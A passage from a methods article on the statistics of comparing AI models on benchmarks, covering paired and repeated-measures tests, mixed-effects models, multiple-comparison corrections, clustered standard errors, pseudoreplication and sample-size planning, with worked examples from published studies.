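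Mandujano Reyes shows the same loss on real data. Six models with roughly 7 billion parameters each answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Repeated-measures ANOVA gave F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005), while one-way ANOVA gave F = 2.90 (p = 0.013). The ratio of the two F values implies that differences between questions made up about 35% of the variance within models.

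As in two-model comparisons, ignoring shared items usually makes the test too cautious, so non-significant results are more doubtful than significant ones. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used one-way ANOVA to compare the ratings AI judges gave the same content in 23 languages. The differences between languages were significant for every judge (p < 0.001), and accounting for the shared content would probably have strengthened that finding. If the same kind of test had given p = 0.2, it could easily have missed a real difference.

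Repeated-measures ANOVA also assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between two models' scores has the same variance for every pair of models. Two versions of one model tend to agree with each other more than with a rival, which violates this assumption. Statistical software can correct for the violation by reducing the degrees of freedom. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) considered the assumption too doubtful for machine learning and recommended a rank-based test instead.

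### The Friedman test

The Friedman test ranks the k models separately on each of N data sets, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. It then asks whether the models' average ranks R_j differ by more than chance would produce:

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the models are equivalent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar illustrates it with four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The average ranks are 3.143 for the default version and 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964 for three tuned versions, which gives χ² = 9.28. A standard refinement converts this to an F statistic of 3.69, with a p-value of about 0.02.

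Rank-based tests suit ordinal scores such as ratings from 1 to 7. ANOVA treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, whereas the Friedman test uses only the order of the models on each item, so it loses information about how large the differences are. In practice the two tests usually agree. Demšar recounts Friedman's own comparison on 56 problems, in which only ANOVA found a significant difference in 2 cases and only the Friedman test did in 4.

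For pass/fail items, the Friedman test adds nothing to repeated-measures ANOVA, because each item has only two possible scores and ranking the models on it merely relabels passes and failures. Mandujano Reyes ran the Friedman test on the MMLU-Pro results as a check and reported that it agreed with the ANOVA (χ² = 22.2). The agreement was guaranteed, because the formula in Demšar's paper converts 22.2 to an F of 4.45, the same value the ANOVA gave. The Friedman test on pass/fail items is also called Cochran's Q. With two models, it becomes the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, which gave 2.29 for A and B.

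### Mixed-effects regression

A regression model can handle pass/fail scores more directly by predicting each response's chance of passing. The simplest useful version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α_m + u_i

Here p is the chance that model m passes item i, p/(1 − p) is the odds of passing, α_m is the model's ability and u_i is the item's easiness. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The abilities are fixed effects, so the regression estimates each one separately. The item terms are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates. A regression with both kinds of effect is a mixed-effects model, and the pass/fail version is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

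Results from these models often appear as odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than the gap in scores. A's overall odds of passing are 168 to 32 and B's are 160 to 40, a ratio of 1.31. A GLMM with one term per item gives an odds ratio of 1.8, which is the 18 items that only A passes divided by the 10 that only B passes. Both ratios are correct, but they differ because the GLMM compares A and B on the same item, while the overall odds mix easy and hard items.

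*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses a GLMM to analyze whether judgments were correct and a related model for confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings model assumes that the ratings reflect a continuous level of confidence and estimates the cut-off points between adjacent ratings, so the ratings need not be evenly spaced.

Mixed models can also handle incomplete data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and 1,117 tasks in 9 benchmarks. Testing every combination once would have taken about 784,000 runs. Classical repeated-measures ANOVA could not have used such data because it needs a complete table.

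However, the evaluator has to choose the right random effects. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with a term for each of the 14 subjects but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between two AI models was 1.57 points, about the same as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

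*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) may have lost some precision in this way. Several models answered the same yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The study's GLMM has a term for each paper and a term for each question, but none for each combination of paper and question, which is the item the models share. The study reports that four models did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

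### NIST AI 800-3

The fullest official case for mixed models in AI evaluation is in NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 report that distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST tested its methods on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models, accessed through their developers' interfaces. The models answered GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions).

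NIST compared three ways to calculate a 95% interval. The simple method averages the scores and uses the ordinary standard error. The "regression-free" method also averages the scores, but it uses repeated responses to each item and calculates the error differently for each kind of accuracy. The third method is a GLMM, which NIST applied only to generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals:

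| Target | Widest interval | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average | – | Regression-free |
| Generalized accuracy | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |

All three methods are valid for generalized accuracy if their assumptions hold. The GLMM's extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, such as the distribution of item difficulty, and NIST claims the advantage only when the GLMM is well specified. An evaluator who doubts those assumptions can use the regression-free method, which is less precise but still valid.

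The GLMM also estimates the difficulty of each item, which can expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

### Corrections for multiple comparisons

A significant overall test doesn't show which models differ, so evaluators usually follow it with tests on pairs of models, called post hoc tests. With many pairs, some will probably be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models on 400 shared items. At least one of the six uncorrected pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of them. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and several corrections are designed to hold it at 5%.

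The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the family-wise error rate to 4.2%. Ten models make 45 pairs, so each p-value must fall below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power then rises by about 46%, and offsetting that increase would take more than twice as many items. If A and B were two of ten models, their scores would have to differ by 8.6 points instead of 5.2 to be significantly different.

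Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

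For six hypothetical p-values, the thresholds are:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

Without correction, five of the six would be significant.

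Tukey's test is designed for comparing every pair of means after ANOVA. It is based on how far apart the highest and lowest means of k equally good models would usually fall by chance, and a pair differs significantly only if its gap exceeds that distance. In the one-way ratings example, the gap needed is 1.45 points under Tukey's test, 1.50 under Bonferroni and 1.09 with no correction. Mandujano Reyes points out that Tukey's guarantee is exact only for balanced designs with independent errors and is approximate in mixed models.

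Comparing nine models only with a baseline takes 9 comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten systems with each other. With 9 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum detectable effect by only 29%. Dunnett's test, which *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used, is slightly less strict.

On the MMLU-Pro data, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and 3 did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. When Mandujano Reyes tested the pairs with the mixed model instead, one of those three was no longer significant after Bonferroni correction, with p = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. A claim about which model ranks higher should not depend on such a small difference.

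Controlling the false discovery rate suits a large leaderboard, where a few wrong entries among many correct ones do limited harm. Family-wise control is better when a single false claim would do serious harm, such as an announcement that one model is safer than another. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its primary tests and labeled the rest as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This division is reasonable if the researchers make it before they see the results.

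### How overall and pairwise tests can disagree

An overall test can be significant even when no pairwise comparison is. In Demšar's decision-tree example, the Friedman test is significant at the 5% level, but the largest gap between two average ranks is 1.18, and the Nemenyi test, a rank-based counterpart of Tukey's, requires 1.25. According to Demšar, these results show only that some of the programs differ. If a researcher had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the default, the required gap would have been 1.17, and the best tuned version would have differed significantly from the default.

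In the Nemenyi test, the other models in the comparison affect a pair's average ranks, which can distort the result for that pair. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed a case in which A beats B on 10 data sets and loses by the same margin on the other 10. The two are level when compared alone, but the test finds a significant difference between them when three more algorithms are included. The test can also miss a real difference. In another of their examples, its power was under 5%, compared with 94% for a direct test of A against B. They recommend testing each pair directly, with a Wilcoxon or sign test, and then correcting for the number of pairs.

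The difference between two models can also be significant when the overall test is not. In the version of the ratings example with shared prompts, the overall p-value is 0.09, but comparing the best and worst models directly gives 0.014. That p-value is valid if the evaluator planned this one comparison in advance, for example because one model is the successor of the other. If the evaluator picked the pair because it had the largest of the six gaps, Tukey's test applies and gives a p-value of about 0.06.

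Schappacher-Tilp and Tilp (2026), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, use an example from exercise science to argue that such conflicts arise because the tests answer different questions. They simulate a fitness study with a control group and two training programs. The overall test gives p = 0.045. For the better program against the control, Tukey's test gives p = 0.051 and a direct test gives p = 0.036. They argue that a researcher who planned in advance to compare each program with the control should use the direct test, without running an overall test first or applying a correction.

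Their argument is convincing for a single planned comparison but less so for two. With two uncorrected tests, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 10%, and doubling the p-value of 0.036 to correct for this gives 0.072. This matters only if the researcher would announce a success when either program worked.

Mandujano Reyes recommends running the overall test first and testing pairs only if it is significant. The pairwise tests still need correction. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* notes that an overall test does not control the family-wise error rate when some effects are real and others are not. If one of ten models is much worse than nine equal ones, the overall test will almost always be significant, and uncorrected tests at the 5% level on the 36 pairs of equal models would produce 1.8 false positives on average. The overall test is also unnecessary,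 since Holm's and Tukey's procedures control the error rate without it.

### The code-generation study

Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, drew several conclusions from non-significant ANOVA results. They tested 20 open models with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters on three sets of Python problems (HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury). Each model wrote 10 programs per problem. The main measure, pass@1, is the share of programs that pass the problem's tests. Pass@2, pass@5 and pass@10 estimate the chance that at least one of 2, 5 or 10 attempts passes.

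They divided the models by size into groups of 7, 5 and 8 models and ran a two-way ANOVA, which tests two factors and their interaction. Size group had a significant effect on pass@1 (p = 0.034), but the benchmark (p = 0.21) and the interaction (p = 0.97) did not. They concluded that the choice of benchmark makes no significant difference and that performance stays relatively stable across coding tasks.

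The unit of analysis was one model's score on one benchmark, so the thousands of generated programs were reduced to 60 scores. Hasan and colleagues treated these scores as independent in the ANOVA, on the grounds that they had evaluated each model separately. But every model contributed three scores, and a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. About 90% of the variation counted as noise in the ANOVA consists of differences between models that persist across all three benchmarks.

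The published scores are enough to redo the pass@1 analysis with each model's three scores kept together:

| Effect | Published F | Published p | Recalculated F | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.59 | 0.21 | 10.2 | 0.0003 |
| Size group | 3.63 | 0.034 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| Interaction | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The benchmark effect becomes clearly significant, with p at about 0.005 even under the strictest correction for unequal variances. The models averaged 35% on HumanEval, 38% on MBPP and 47% on Mercury. The published result therefore cannot support the claim that the choice of benchmark makes little difference.

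For size, the error had the opposite effect and made the evidence look stronger than it was. A model's size is the same on every benchmark, so the relevant sample is 20 models rather than 60 scores, and the original analysis counted each model three times. However, the recalculated p-value of 0.29 does not show that size is irrelevant. The study includes eight model families at more than one size, and in all eight the larger versions have higher average pass@1 scores. If size made no difference, the probability of such a consistent result would be less than 1%. Comparing models within a family removes the large differences between families, much as pairing removes differences between items.

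The interaction measures how much the advantage of larger models changes from one benchmark to another. It remains non-significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The largest group led the smallest by 10 points on HumanEval and 14 on Mercury, and the 95% interval for the change in that lead runs from about −9 to +16 points. The interaction also compares only group averages, so it does not show that individual models' scores are stable across benchmarks. Phi-1, for example, scored 52% on HumanEval and 22% on MBPP.

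Hasan and colleagues also describe code generation time as "statistically similar" across model sizes, based on a one-way ANOVA with p = 0.22. The analysis appropriately used one average per model, but the three size groups, from smallest to largest, averaged 1.6, 2.3 and 3.2 seconds. The 95% interval for the difference between the largest and smallest groups runs from −0.3 to 3.4 seconds, so the data are consistent both with no difference and with the largest models taking about three times as long as the smallest.

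Another one-way ANOVA compared scores in four programming languages and found no significant difference (p = 0.46 for pass@1), though the median score was 25% in Java and 16% in C++. Every model was tested in all four languages, so this test has the same weakness as the benchmark comparison. In the abstract, Hasan and colleagues take the result as a sign that small models generalize across programming languages, but later in the paper they warn that a lack of significance does not mean complete equality between languages.

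## Grouped items and repeated responses

Hasan and colleagues counted each model three times in their ANOVA because they treated related scores as separate evidence. Evaluators can make the same mistake with items and responses. Suppose they ran the 200 alignment questions a second time and both models gave exactly the same answers. The evaluators would learn almost nothing new about which model is better on questions of this kind. But if they entered all 400 pairs of responses into McNemar's test, the discordant counts would double from 18 and 10 to 36 and 20, and the chi-squared p-value would fall from 0.13 to 0.03. If they pooled ten identical runs, the p-value would be below 0.00001.

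The usual standard error formula divides a variance by n, which is correct only if the n scores are independent, meaning that one score does not help to predict another once the average is known. Scores from related items or repeated answers usually carry less information than the same number of independent scores, so the formula makes both the standard error and the p-value too small.

### The clustered standard error and the design effect

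Many benchmarks group their items. A reading-comprehension benchmark asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such data, a technique from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of items, s_ic is the score on item i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over every pair of different items in the same group. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below it. If the items in a group are unrelated, the pairs' contributions roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all items in a group always have the same score, the formula treats each group as a single item.

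For groups of equal size, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Grouping multiplies the variance of a score by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the scores on two items from the same group. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Suppose the 200 alignment questions came from 40 scenarios with five questions each, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, A's standard error would rise from 2.6 to 3.8 points, and the 200 questions would give the same precision as about 91 independent ones.

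In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the item-by-item differences, so grouping increases the standard error only if some scenarios suit one model better than the other. If ρ for the differences were 0.2, the standard error of A's 4-point lead would rise from 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the 95% interval of −1.2 to +9.2 points would widen to −2.9 to +10.9.

Miller measured the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect:

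| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension. DROP has nearly three times as many items, but its score is less precise for a benchmark of its size because it has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about 3 in RACE-H, and scores on questions about the same passage are more alike. If the standard error of a difference were too small by the same ratios, a nominal 5% test would find a significant difference between two equally good models 52% of the time on DROP, 30% on MGSM and 7% on RACE-H.

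### Measured effects on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping by repeatedly drawing small benchmarks from a larger pool. The first pool came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school math questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered the problems. Each draw contained 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates changed. Qiu made 1,000 draws of each kind and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool:

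| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of ordinary interval | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The score varied more than three times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide. Templates accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in the model's success rate, so more problems from the same template added little information.

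With the estimated ρ of 0.74, the design effect for ten problems per template is 7.7, so the standard deviation should grow 2.8-fold. It actually grew about 3.5-fold. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but a draw of 100 templates used up a large share of the pool, so those draws varied less than the formula assumes. After Qiu corrected for this, the predicted increase was 3.49-fold, and the increase measured on questions not used in the estimate was 3.52-fold.

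Qiu concludes that differences of 10 points or more between models can be noise on a 10-template subset. This is clearly true if each model answers a separately drawn subset, because two equally good models would then score at least 10 points apart about 44% of the time. If both models answer the same 100 problems, some of the luck in the choice of templates cancels. Qiu measured the spread of single scores, not of paired differences, so the results do not show how much cancels.

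Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu analyzed public results from 129 submissions and found that, for a typical submission, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in outcomes. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all 500, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Even a small ρ can matter when groups are large. With 20 tasks per repository and a ρ of 0.037, the design effect is 1.7.

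Methods that account for grouping can fail when there are few groups. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups instead of single items, to preserve the relationship between items. On SWE-bench, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. With a single group, the clustered standard error is also zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero.

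Differences between repositories cannot be estimated from one repository's data, so Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results or a pilot run and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the concentrated draws to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench. Three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as ten for planning a SWE-bench evaluation. The correction was inadequate for pass@16, where coverage was 76% with ten templates. Qiu cautions that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

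The choice of groups also needs care, because the formula fits any grouping that explains variation. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. Each draw included all the problems from 12 of the 35 groups. The formula predicted a 3.14-fold increase in spread, fairly close to the measured 2.87-fold increase, but the increase came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulty between draws. When Qiu held the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage.

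### Repeated responses to one item

Several responses to one item also form a group. Suppose a model gives 20 responses to each of 50 items, and its chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. As in Miller's earlier example, the variance across items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. A single response to a random item has a variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. The evaluator could calculate three standard errors:

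| Calculation | Formula | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent responses | √((1/4)/1,000) | 1.6 |
| Generalized accuracy | √((1/12 + (1/6)/20)/50) | 4.3 |
| Benchmark accuracy | √(((1/6)/20)/50) | 1.3 |

The first calculation is wrong for both targets. For generalized accuracy, n is 50, the number of items. With ρ = (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3, the design effect is 1 + 19/3 = 7.3, so the 1,000 responses give the same precision as about 136 independent ones. Collecting more responses to the same 50 items could not raise that number above 150. For benchmark accuracy, n is 1,000, but the standard error of 1.6 is slightly too large because it includes variation between items.

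A comparison of two models can go wrong in either direction. Suppose a second model has the same spread of expected scores, and the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5 across items. The p-values for a gap of 5 or 10 points would be:

| Analysis | Standard error of difference (points) | p for a 5-point gap | p for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate responses per model | 2.2 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
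| 50 item averages, unpaired | 6.1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 50 item averages, paired | 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The paired analysis of item averages is correct for generalized accuracy. Counting every response separately wrongly makes the 5-point gap significant, and would give a significant result for about a third of pairs of equally good models. Averaging by item but ignoring the pairing wrongly makes the 10-point gap non-significant. If the question were only which model does better on these 50 items, the standard error would be 1.8 points and even the 5-point gap would have a p-value below 0.01.

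Authors who recognize that their data are dependent do not always distinguish these two problems. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured stereotypes in ten models with prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Bhatnagar rejected standard ANOVA because the same prompts recurred in all six languages, and argued that treating them as independent would inflate false positives. Bhatnagar was right to reject the test but gave an incomplete reason. Shared prompts usually make an ordinary ANOVA too cautious in a comparison between languages. The greater risk of false positives comes from repetition within a language, where six open models all scored the same prompts.

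Bhatnagar says the remedy is a mixed-effects model with a term for each prompt, but reports Friedman and Wilcoxon tests. These tests keep scores matched across languages, but they treat related scores as independent unless the analyst first averages each prompt's scores across models. The effect of language on the open models was significant (p < 0.001) but small, with a Kendall's W of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the languages rank in the same order every time.

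### Pseudoreplication in questionnaire studies

Pseudoreplication is the error of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. It is a particular danger in studies that give psychological questionnaires to language models, because another thousand responses cost very little. *Establishing best practices in large language model research* compares this to asking the same question 250 times of one person who has no memory of earlier answers, and analyzing the results as if 250 people had answered.

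*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) separates three levels that researchers often confuse. The unit of observation is one response to one item in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researchers sampled or manipulated independently, such as a session, a prompt or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which they draw their conclusion. If they average 20 runs into one mean per model, the model is the unit of analysis and its 20 runs count as one data point.

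Researchers disagree about whether repeated responses are independent. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes trials from one model as "intrinsically independent" because the model keeps no memory between them. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite view because every trial samples from the same distribution. That argument is weak, since separate draws from one distribution are the standard example of independent data. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives a better account, in which responses from fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's output for one prompt but are not independent participants. They support a narrow interval for how this model answers this prompt, but provide little evidence about other prompts or models.

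Repeated answers can be almost identical. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), a software pipeline for giving models questionnaires, found that ten runs of one questionnaire often had a standard deviation below 0.1 on a 7-point scale. Suppose two models' average scores differed by 0.1 points, and each model had a standard deviation of 0.1 across ten runs. A t-test on the runs would give p = 0.04, even though the difference is tiny and a different wording might reverse it.

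*The Ethics Engine* presents this consistency as evidence of stable values in the models. But repeating one prompt cannot show whether the answers depend on its wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They combined five versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the question wording and the answer symbols into 625 prompts per question and persona, all meant to be equivalent. Switching from one such prompt to another typically moved the distribution of answers by half a point to one point on a 5-point scale. For many questions, these changes explained more of the variation than the persona did. The models were small and the researchers read the answers from token probabilities, so larger models that write out their answers may be more stable.

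Shared prompt wording can make a standard test almost useless. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* describes simulated surveys in which personas played by a model say whether they would buy a product. Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of a request for sneakers in half and compared the halves as if they described different products. There was no real difference, but the sign and Wilcoxon tests gave significant results more than 80% of the time in some settings. Both tests treat the personas as independent, although a wording that made one persona more likely to say yes often had the same effect on others. Adding personas made the tests more sensitive without averaging out chance differences between the two sets of wordings.

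Helm and Priebe corrected this by treating the wording as the unit of analysis. They averaged the difference over all personas for each wording, then ran a permutation test that swapped the two products' labels one wording at a time. On the same sneaker data, the false-positive rate stayed close to or below the nominal level.

If an evaluator presents all 200 alignment questions with a single set of instructions, no later correction can show how much the result would change with different wording. The same limit applies to Qiu's single repository. According to Lin, ordinary clustered standard errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 groups and need a small-sample correction. Lin also says that results from fewer than five models should count only as descriptions of those models. Two models are enough for a comparison between those two, because that inference depends on the number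 of independent items.

### Why setting the temperature to zero does not help

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so repeated responses are identical or nearly identical. Using zero removes the temptation to count these responses separately, but it does not make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise.

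Miller considers true/false items on which a model's chance of passing is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, the model always passes the items that it would otherwise pass more than half the time and always fails the rest. The variance within items disappears, but the variance across items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 50 items, the standard error is then 7.1 points, the same as for a single response per item at the normal temperature. Averaging 20 responses per item would reduce the standard error to 4.3 points at the normal temperature but would not change it at zero temperature.

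Lowering the temperature to zero can also bias the score. If the chances of passing run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The shift may differ between models, so a gap measured at zero may not hold at the temperature users encounter. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. For multiple-choice items that need no written reasoning, he recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the random variation in responses without changing the model's behavior, but questions about the same passage remain related and still need a clustered standard error.

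## How many items and responses a comparison needs

The 4-point gap between A and B was non-significant on 200 items. How informative that result is depends on how likely a test with 200 items is to detect a real gap of that size. Evaluators can calculate this probability before collecting responses if they can estimate how much the difference between the models varies from item to item.

### The sample-size formula

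Let δ be the true gap between two models, V the variance of the difference in their scores on one item, and n the number of items. The observed gap scatters around δ with a standard error of √(V/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time and power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest gap that the design detects with 80% power, the minimum detectable effect, is therefore

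δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n)

Solving for n gives the number of items needed to detect a chosen gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² = 7.85 × V/δ²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier rises from 7.85 to 10.5.

With pass/fail items and one response per item, V depends almost entirely on how often the models disagree. The squared difference is 1 on items where they disagree and 0 on the rest, so V = d − δ², where d is the share of items where they disagree. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, drop the δ² term, which slightly overstates the number of items needed. They give 2.80 × √(d/n) as the smallest detectable difference, which benchmark designers can commit to in advance, and trace the underlying calculation to Miettinen (1968).

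A and B disagree on 14% of items, so the minimum detectable effect with 200 items is 2.80 × √(0.14/200), or 7.4 points. Detecting a true gap of 4 points would take 7.85 × 0.14/0.04², or about 690 items. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,440 items per model. With 200 items, a true 4-point gap is 1.52 standard errors, so the observed gap would pass the 1.96 threshold about 33% of the time.

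In this design, an observed gap becomes significant at 5.2 points rather than 7.4, but an evaluator who planned for a true gap of 5.2 points would miss it half the time.

| Items | Detectable gap at 14% discordance (points) | Detectable gap at 25% discordance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many items. The normal approximation gives 14.8 points for 50 items, which is impossible because two models that disagree on 14% of items cannot differ by more than 14 points. The approximation is unreliable here because only about 7 discordant items are expected. The exact McNemar test needs at least 6 discordant items to reach significance, even if they all favor A, and 28% of samples would contain fewer than 6, so its power could not exceed 72%.

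These figures assume independent items and a single planned comparison. Grouping multiplies the number of items needed by the design effect, and correcting for many comparisons raises the smallest detectable gap. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 items, the smallest detectable gap was 0.28 standard deviations of the paired difference for one comparison and 0.48 after correcting for all 666.

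### Finding the discordance rate in advance

The discordance rate varies widely between benchmarks, and a harder benchmark does not necessarily have a higher one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected item-level results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and a compressed version of it on one task. The median discordance rate was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. The median was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 4.8% on GPQA, which has much harder science questions. By the formula above, detecting a 2-point gap at those rates would take about 2,750 items on MMLU and 940 on GPQA.

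Unrelated models usually disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models for *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired variance V is close to p(1 − p), where p is the score of one of the models. The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as that of a single score. For A, which scores 84%, this formula gives a variance of 0.134, close to the actual 0.138. For models that score around 50%, it gives 0.25, the higher rate in the table.

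Wang explains the rule by assuming that the chance of passing varies across items according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so most items are either very likely or very unlikely to be passed. If two models have the same chance u of passing an item, they disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages to p(1 − p) over that distribution. The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice benchmarks when models score near chance. All the data came from tests of correctness, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds for alignment questions.

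A pilot run is safer when the evaluators can afford one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that agreement rates between models on the validation set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, almost perfectly predicted those on its test set (a correlation of 0.99 across pairs of 144 models). They also recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for tests that have no simple formula. For A and B, the steps would be:

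1. Assume true rates, such as 9% of items that only A passes, 5% that only B passes and 86% on which they agree.
2. Draw 200 items at random with these rates and run the planned test.
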